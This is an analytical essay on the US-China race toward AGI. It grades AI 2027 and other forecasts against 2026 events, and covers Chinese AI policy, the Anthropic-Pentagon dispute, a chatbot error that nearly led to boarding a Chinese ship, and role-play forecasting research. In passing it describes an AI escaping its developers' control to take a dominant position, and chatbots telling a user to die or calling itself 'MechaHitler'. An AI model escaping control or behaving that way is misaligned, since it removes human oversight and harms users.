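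Two contributors to that collection disagree about whether a faster race would make this more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. Two Moonshots offers some support for both views. In line with Kreps's concern about misjudgment, the players couldn't tell whether the technical claims were true. Those who most feared losing the lead also wanted to skip the government's usual procedures, which is the kind of neglect Brundage warns about. But RAND had written both the unverified claims and the tight deadline into the scenario.

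The players also had no choice about whether China was racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list several assumptions behind the case for an American race, including that AGI is feasible soon and that some other country is racing or probably will. If China isn't trying to build AGI quickly, the US largely loses its urgent reason to race. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. A group that started with that assessment might give very different advice from one that had just heard about a US$200 billion programme.

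Governments could reduce the pressure to attack without settling how large the advantage is. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, suggests making AI facilities hard to destroy, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring a rival, for example by sharing technology. The threat of retaliation is weak against cyberattacks or sabotage because the victim may not know who was responsible. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy relies more on resilience. If a country expects its own AI industry to survive an attack and keep developing, it has less reason to strike first when a rival pulls ahead.

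### Why a lead might last

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes an early and forceful case that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He argues that the United States could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the military balance, but that superintelligence would affect all of them at once.

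The case depends mainly on AI speeding up research, including research on AI. Rendall and colleagues cite Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it down. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast.

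A short lead becomes much more valuable if AGI makes research ten times as fast. Suppose one country reaches AGI six months before its rival. At the ordinary pace of research, it would be half a year of progress ahead. At ten times that pace, it would complete five years' worth of progress before the rival gets AGI. Its army could then have weapons the rival hasn't begun to design, rather than weapons similar to the rival's.

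If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it stays six months behind on the calendar and five years behind in technology. The gap closes only if the leader slows down or the rival speeds up more or finds a way to copy the leader's work. If the leader reached a natural limit to what research can achieve, the rival would therefore catch up six months later, unless the leader had used that time to do something the rival couldn't undo.

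Most proposals for what the leader might do are military. Some analysts worry that AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leader could destroy them, or build a missile defence with no gaps. Others expect AI to help attackers invent new biological weapons. A leader might also secretly compromise its rival's computer networks before a confrontation. A more peaceful leader could try to outgrow the rest of the world, as in Davidson's argument, but that would normally take years of restricting what others could copy.

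Using a lead this way would be extremely dangerous. A rival that saw an attack coming could strike first. The leader might also be wrong about its own superiority, because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues think current assessments are often very inaccurate, so each side might believe it would win.

The leader might also lose control of its AI, which might then take the dominant position the leader had hoped for, as happened in "Optimal China". A country that spent the six months checking its system might have a better chance of benefiting from it, but the checks would use up its lead.

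### Why a lead might be brief

Theft is the quickest way for a follower to catch up. A spy who copies a model's weights can save years of research, but a stolen model still needs chips to run on. If the leader has five times as many chips as its rival, it can run five times as many copies. In "Optimal China", one American company's AIs made up about a fifth of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. A rival that stole the company's model would have had equally capable AI but could not have run as many copies.

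How much this matters depends on what the copies do. With five times as many AI researchers, the leader might soon have a better model again, and the thief would have to steal again. If a shortage of chips were limiting research, extra researchers would help less, but the leader would still have more chips for experiments. So the argument from theft is strongest if a rival can steal repeatedly, or if a single stolen model is good enough for its purposes, as it might be for a government that mainly wanted to protect its networks.

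Rivals can also prepare defences. James Fearon lists ways a nuclear power could protect its forces even from a superintelligence: decoys, random movements, computers kept off any network, and different means of delivering a warhead. The attacker couldn't properly test its plan, since the only realistic test would be a nuclear war.

The arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and its opponent has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, it is about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker once might fool it everywhere. An attack would be reckless even at 99.9%, and much more so at 99%, but the attacker would have trouble finding out which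 was its true success rate.

Fearon's argument doesn't rule out a lasting advantage in trade, intelligence or conventional war, and it is less reassuring for countries with few or no nuclear weapons. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction. A lead over China would give the United States only limited protection against that threat.

The slow spread of new technology is another reason to expect less from a lead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them throughout the economy, which takes decades, rather than by inventing them first. On his account, the United States rose in the late 19th century largely because it had enough engineers to bring new manufacturing methods into ordinary factories.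 In *The Real AI Race* (2025), which Kreps and colleagues cite, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre likewise argue that the United States needs more than innovation to compete with China, and describe five AI races between the two countries.

Slow adoption doesn't help the follower if both countries are equally slow. In the invented example below, the leader reaches AGI in January 2030 and its rival reaches it six months later. Each then has to adopt it widely in its armed forces and industry.

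| Case | Leader is using it widely | Rival is using it widely | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need three years | January 2033 | July 2033 | Leader, by 6 months |
| The rival steals the model in March 2030, and both need three years | January 2033 | March 2033 | Leader, by 2 months |
| The leader needs three years and the rival two | January 2033 | July 2032 | Rival, by 6 months |
| The leader needs one year and the rival three | January 2031 | July 2033 | Leader, by 30 months |

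If both countries need three years to adopt the technology, the delay postpones the leader's advantage without shortening it. The rival can use the extra time to steal the model or prepare its defences, but the delay alone doesn't help it. It overtakes the leader only if it adopts the technology faster. Ding's argument therefore implies that a country that gets the technology first could lose its lead if it can't persuade its hospitals, factories and generals to change how they work.

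Someone who expects a lasting advantage would point to the bottom row. AGI might redesign factories, write the software that connects old systems and train the staff, which could cut three years to one. But the advantage would last only if the rival couldn't do the same with its own AGI. Otherwise, the rival would be ready in July 2031, only six months behind. Ding's historical evidence comes from technologies that couldn't help people install them, so it is good evidence about laws, habits and construction times, which AI can't easily change, but weaker evidence about tasks that AI could take over.

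### The case against automatic dominance

Jacob Stokes brings several of these objections together in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy institute in Washington. He takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it exists or soon will. He calls his analysis "informed speculation" based on history and international relations. He concludes that neither the United States nor China would automatically become dominant by building AGI.

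A country would first have to turn AGI into wealth, power or influence. The system would need to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply or better than the alternatives. AGI that could manage a port is of little use to the port if it costs more than the current staff or can't control the cranes. CNAS warns that in some cases the conversion might not work at all.

Stokes describes five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one of them more influence over the world's information, or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape control or act against its developers' intentions on a large scale, or have political effects at home and abroad. A country could easily gain in one way and lose in another. For example, if AGI made its economy grow quickly while putting millions of people out of work, the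 government might be richer but too preoccupied with unrest to use its new power.

He then divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. A first-mover advantage matters most in the third phase, but it might be hard to tell when that phase begins. If AGI arrives gradually or in secret, the two countries may not know that one of them has won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that a race needs a clear goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They also think losing would be much less frightening if AI didn't bring a decisive strategic advantage.

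This is a reasonable case against treating AGI as a finish line, but it doesn't rule out a determined government turning AGI into dominance within a year or two. Stokes's phases don't show how long each would last, and no player or rival tested his conclusion. Like the wargame designers, he had to begin by choosing which future to examine. But he assumed AGI and then asked what would have to happen before it produced power, while many players in RAND's games had to give their advice before they could work that out.

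His account of China also makes the opening of Two Moonshots look less typical. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. China's approach is mixed and still developing. A crash programme is still possible, since a government can change its mind quickly, especially if it sees Washington starting one.

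CNAS still recommends preparing in case coming first matters. It wants the United States to keep American technology out of China's AI development, track the main inputs to AGI, and run an exercise on when and how to intervene if China is close to building AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. If the US government thought it could do this, it would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack while China was ahead.

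## How have the AI scenarios compared with events so far?

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, so by December 2026 readers could check about 20 months of its scenario. Its predictions about technology and money have held up fairly well. Progress was slower than predicted in 2025, but it sped up enough in 2026 that the authors, who had pushed back their forecast dates, moved them earlier again. Few people have graded its predictions about governments, partly because the most important ones are set in 2027.

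### How the authors score their scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) uses a multiplier called the "pace of progress". A score of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, between two and three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. Its valuation therefore grew at a little under half the predicted pace (the official score was 44%).

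AI Futures Project estimated that progress across 15 numerical predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The team also uses this figure to adjust the later dates in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, takeoff runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

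The 65% depends on how the scores are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To keep those seven from dominating, the authors averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Takeoff would start in May 2027 at 84% and in April 2028 at 58%.

Some of the 2025 predictions were close and others were well off.

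| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The clearest miss was the forecast for the coding benchmark. The best score was 72% when the story began, and the scenario predicted a rise to 85%, but the score reached only 74.5%. The target may have been too close to the test's practical ceiling. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems.

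Revenue is probably the better sign of how useful AI had become, because it measures what customers paid to use AI. Valuations had also caught up by spring 2026, when the largest AI companies were worth close to the $1 trillion in the scenario.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up a company's own software research. Everything that happens in the plot in 2027 depends on this speed-up, but nobody can observe it directly. Most of the shortfall came from the authors lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. The speed-up then grew about as quickly as they had expected.

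The score for coding time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete) depends on which of the authors' predictions is used. Progress was about as fast as on a central path from their timelines model (1.04 times the predicted pace), but only about two-thirds as fast as on the mistaken graph they had shared online (0.66 times).

AI Futures Project judges most of the story's non-numerical predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, such as the prediction that AI companies would train models to follow a written specification, which they were already doing when the story came out. Others are harder to judge. The group predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this behaviour but not all of it, and the group left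 open whether the incident counts against the prediction. The group is grading its own work, but it has published its scores in a spreadsheet so that anyone can dispute them.

At least one prediction came true early. In the story, the leading company keeps a model from the public in January 2027 and limits knowledge of it to a small group. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organisations. The story also predicted that hacking ability would arise as a side effect of training models to write code, and Anthropic explained Mythos's hacking ability the same way.

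By August 2026 the authors had graded the scenario again and thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as it had predicted. That is a good record for forecasts made 16 months earlier, but it covers the easier part of the scenario, since the forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extended trends. The 2027 part requires AI to take over AI research. The 70% to 90% figure can't show whether this will happen, because it measures only speed and is based on the assumption that events are following the scenario's path.

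### The changing dates

The authors changed their forecasts repeatedly during 2026. Their main milestone was the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
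| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder. It is roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR's time horizon had been doubling more quickly than they thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. No measurement required this second change, which reflected his judgement of how hard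 the job is. At a steady four months per doubling, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the team tried a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the extra speed doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo thought programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, an extra speed of 1, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, an extra speed of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the forecast for the Automated Coder is May 2028.

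Each of his inputs was open to serious dispute. The table changes one at a time and keeps the rest of his estimates.

| Current speed of programmers | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times normal | 3.5 months (from Anthropic's staff surveys, with a correction) | November 2027 |
| 4 times normal (Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
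| 1.04 times normal (the low end of a METR study) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But METR thought its study's estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo reasonably chose a figure in between, but a forecaster could have defended any date from 2027 to 2030 with evidence available that month.

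The new method gave dates similar to those from time horizons and from company revenue, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and fed them into the same larger model, so all three estimates could be wrong for the same reasons.

### The November surprise

In early November METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because other bottlenecks,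 such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, limit the gains from extra labour.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the team's models.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. Its central estimate attributes 80% of a twofold acceleration to AI on a multiplicative scale, so AI's part is about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8). If the same share applies across the whole range, AI's part could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. A figure of 1.2 would have been much less surprising. The evidence also comes from one company.

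If the central estimate is right, it is a reason both to expect AI sooner and to trust the model less. Suppose someone in August was 80% confident that the model was sound, and put the chance of this much acceleration by November at 4% if it was sound and 40% if it wasn't. Seeing the acceleration should have lowered their confidence to about 29% (0.032 ÷ 0.112).

The team updated the model mainly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But only a small minority of the model's futures matched, and the ones in which AI takes off early are probably unusual in other ways too. The median date moved later when the team also required the acceleration in May to have been only 1.2.

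The team therefore also used several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027, and reports from staff about their own productivity gave mid-2028. After weighing these estimates, every member of the team thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They had some hypotheses about why their model had been wrong, but no firm conclusion.

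Other forecasters agreed more about the direction of the change than about its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks people were partly reacting late to evidence they had ignored, much of which had been public for months.

Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they think progress will then stall in other fields, where companies would have to collect data slowly from the real world. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.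 Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction but is more worried. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on whether better AI improves AI research enough to produce still better AI, even with a fixed supply of chips.

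The forecasters' central dates look fragile because they moved so much in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved by about two years, once because of a new model's performance and once partly because of a new method. His stated ranges did better. In August he gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and all of his 2026 medians for that milestone fall inside this range. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which honestly reflects his uncertainty but is too wide to be much use to a planner.

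### The sceptics' forecast

FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed a much later date to the original timelines work, and during 2025 they looked increasingly right. By January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032, about the same as theirs. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved back towards their original dates, while FutureSearch moved only from 2032 to 2031. It still thought that research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments were real, but it had become less sure that they would slow development much.

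Neither group's predicted date for automated coding had arrived by November, so comparing the two groups measured how each had reacted to the latest news. A reader would have concluded in January that the cautious forecasters were right, but by November the other group seemed more likely to be.

### Other forecasts

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years. The grader counted 19 as totally correct: 7 of 9 for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

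This decline is expected as a forecast ages, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* still finds the overall pace accurate. Some events happened earlier than the essay predicted. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The essay overestimated the effect of AI-generated propaganda. Kokotajlo, who reviewed his own essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), has since acknowledged that such propaganda was less effective than feared.

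That record is impressive for 2021, but people graded the essay because it already looked good. A fair test of detailed scenario writing would also count the forgotten essays from that year.

A survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress, avoids this problem because it recorded everyone's answers in advance. AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI risk, to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

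| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
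| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but real-world effects less well. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were more convinced of rapid progress than nearly anyone else. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. If they had tripled the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, as the bolder forecasters might have done, their forecast would have been $19.2 billion, which is still too low. *AI 2027* predicted revenue more accurately, though for one company rather than three.

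They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", but OpenAI later did so. More experienced forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could already help with biological work.

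The survey also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted about as accurately as people who expected them later. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world by 2030 can agree with someone who thinks it will take until 2045 about next year's test scores, but disagree about what a high score means. A good record on benchmarks, or on the first 20 months of *AI 2027*, therefore gives little reason to prefer one date for AGI over another.

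Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, has a mixed record. He was right that companies would spend enormous sums on data centres, and they have spent even more than he projected. He expected annualised AI revenue to reach $100 billion by mid-2026. That spring, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion. His forecast was too high, but not bad for one made two years earlier, given how fast revenue grew. His predictions of AGI in 2027 and a formal American government project by 2027 or 2028 are not yet due.

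His clearest wrong prediction matters more for the US-China race. He expected freely available models to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret. Instead, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek kept releasing models only months behind the best American ones. His case for locking down the laboratories assumed that secrecy would give the United States a durable lead. Secrecy might still protect a lead of a few months, but most of his argument depends on a longer one.

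Intelligence Rising was not meant as a forecast, but real AI progress turned out closer to the game's technology tree than to its designers' own estimates. They had deliberately made the tree faster than they thought realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that, even after running these accelerated futures repeatedly, they were unprepared for their gut reaction when such rapid progress appeared in a real product. They found it easier to adjust their analysis than their instincts. Because the designers had disagreed with the tree, its accuracy doesn't show that they understood AI progress well. It does suggest that experts who build an exercise around their own best guess may leave out what actually happens.

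### Has China centralised its AI research?

The published gradings of *AI 2027* mostly cover American companies and their products. The scenario's geopolitical claims become important in mid-2026, when China begins to nationalise its AI research. In the scenario, China's leading AI company, DeepCent, heads a national collective, and a new zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant houses the collective's giant data centre.

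There is little sign so far that China is rushing to build AGI. FutureSearch reviewed the scenario in April 2026, found China noticeably absent from events, and lowered its estimate of how large a part China would play. Around the same time, Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, a policy that protects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei but makes it harder for Chinese AI companies to train large models. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have encouraged its companies to buy the chips.

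In late 2026, Chinese companies were also still releasing strong models for anyone to download. A state that had pooled its researchers for a secret race would have good reason to stop them. On the public evidence, this part of the scenario is either late or wrong, although there could be a smaller hidden programme, and the government could centralise quickly if it changed its mind.

### How large is the gap?

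In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026, before the theft. Real-world estimates for that period put the best downloadable Chinese models three to six months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

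The gap depends on what the test measures. In October, Epoch AI found that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more militarily than most of the skills in an overall index. Public models are also a poor guide to what companies have in their laboratories. In April 2026, Anthropic had the most advanced model, Mythos Preview, but kept it from most customers, so a comparison of products on sale would have missed it. The head of the team that tested it estimated that competitors would need 6 to 18 months to match it.

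If we compare only public models, *AI 2027* was about right, or slightly too pessimistic about China. But nobody outside the companies and governments concerned can properly check its claim about each side's best models.

### Theft

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, a fictional American model, in February 2027, so that prediction is not yet due. By spring 2026, there was no publicly known case of Chinese spies copying the weights of a leading American model. That is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a successful spy would keep quiet and the company might too.

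Chinese developers could also catch up by training their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, which requires only access to the product. American companies have accused them of doing this. If the accusations are true, distillation helps explain how China could stay close without a theft like the one in the story.

Distillation works only on models that a developer can query, so as companies keep more of their best systems private, distillation becomes less useful and theft more attractive. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the weights too. This is a prediction, so it shouldn't be counted as a success for the scenario.

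Theft was far more common in Intelligence Rising than in the public record. Either much more theft happens than the public knows about, or the game makes theft too easy or too tempting, and public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### Who controls the laboratories?

The American government became more involved with AI companies, as *AI 2027* predicted, but the relationship developed differently. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in early 2026, and the two grow steadily closer. By May 2027, people with foreign ties or sympathies for AI safety are losing influence inside the company.

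Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop certain limits on how its models could be used, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies connected to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. According to FutureSearch, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company remove its safeguards. A federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused and expanded its own Pentagon contract.

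FutureSearch sees a close parallel between the dispute and the story's purge of safety sympathisers, and thinks the dispute makes later parts of the scenario more likely. As in the story, officials treated a commitment to safety as a kind of disloyalty. But in the story, individuals lose influence inside a company that works closely with the government, whereas in reality the government tried to exclude a whole company and a court stopped it. If both outcomes count as confirming the prediction, it is hard to say what would have refuted it.

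OpenAI's behaviour fits the story better. The plot depends on at least one leading company being on good terms with the government, and OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. The Pentagon didn't control OpenAI's research, but in the story the oversight committee doesn't gain that kind of control until October 2027.

### Diplomacy

Both endings of *AI 2027* place the agreements between Washington and Beijing after 2027, when both sides already have superhuman AI, so nobody can judge the accuracy of this part of the scenario yet. Meetings between leaders, or statements that they want to keep AI under human control, would not be enough to confirm or refute it, because the agreements in the story set binding limits on what each side's AI can do.

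The games give a more immediate prediction about cooperation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players found it hard to cooperate and usually managed it only after governments had nationalised companies or partnered with them. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. The researchers also found that American elections disrupted long-term strategy, while the Chinese teams were generally more consistent. To test the finding about deception against events, someone would need to follow a real agreement long enough to see whether either side broke it.

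Over 43 games, the facilitators themselves became more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict, and more willing to accept China "winning" a race as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. The games' rules helped cause these changes.

### The Chinese ship

The closest thing to a real US-China crisis involving AI in 2026 came from ordinary office software. On 18 September, CNN reported that a false intelligence report, produced with the help of a chatbot, had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report, which circulated across the military and caused alarm, claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

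*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up the result in the military's usual format, which officers were used to trusting. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

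CNN based its account on four people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the boarding preparations. It could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responsible for special operations in the Pacific answered its questions. Later articles mostly repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. A boarding would have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, and one source thought the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion about what China would have done, and a boarding might have ended in a protest and an apology.

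Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the technology industry has been too absorbed in imaginary catastrophes to notice a real one. His criticism is partly true of the scenarios. *AI 2027* and Two Moonshots are both about a race, and in *AI 2027* the race itself creates the danger of war, through theft, retaliation and fear of the other side's lead. But in the incident CNN described, the AI was neither superhuman nor misaligned, and nobody was trying to win a race to AGI.

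The hurry to adopt AI may still have contributed. In January 2026 Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Military organisations used different systems and had no single standard for checking AI output. Brundage's warning that countries in a hurry neglect safety applies here, although he was writing about the race to build AGI.

Designers could easily put such an error into a game by giving one team a polished intelligence report that is false. Players in Two Moonshots already doubted some of the technical claims they received, but they had no raw intelligence to check. In CNN's account, checking the raw intelligence kept the soldiers off the ship.

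## Do role-play and scenario writing improve forecasts?

The best evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand. He gave people descriptions of real conflicts, most of them disguised, and had some of them act out the parties' roles. The role-playing groups' decisions matched the real ones about twice as often as game theorists' predictions did. Scenario writing has a weaker record, and in one well-known test it made experts' forecasts worse.

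### Students against game theorists

Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) used six conflicts, four of them from earlier research by Scott Armstrong, a long-standing advocate of role-play. In one, nurses were on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. In another, American football players and team owners were fighting over revenue. All participants received the same description of each conflict and the same short list of possible decisions, including the one the parties had actually made.

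The role-players were mostly university students. Each took on a single role before reading about the conflict. In the nurses' dispute, groups of five met wearing name badges: two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They could improvise and talk in private as long as they stayed in character. After about an hour, each group chose the decision from a list that matched the one it had reached, and Green counted that choice as the group's forecast. In 18 of the 22 groups, the forecast matched the actual decision.

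Other students used what Green calls unaided judgement. They read about the conflict and all the roles, then picked the most likely decision. Green also emailed 558 people, nearly all members of game theory societies, and received predictions from 21, who spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

Some commentators suggested that other conflicts might suit game theory better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict in their own research. One was an employee's complaint about her pay grade, and another was a takeover battle between two American telephone companies. The third was a 1975 dispute in which Syria and Iraq massed troops on their border when Syria's new dam reduced the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq.

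The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts that Green used in his final comparison.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
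| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

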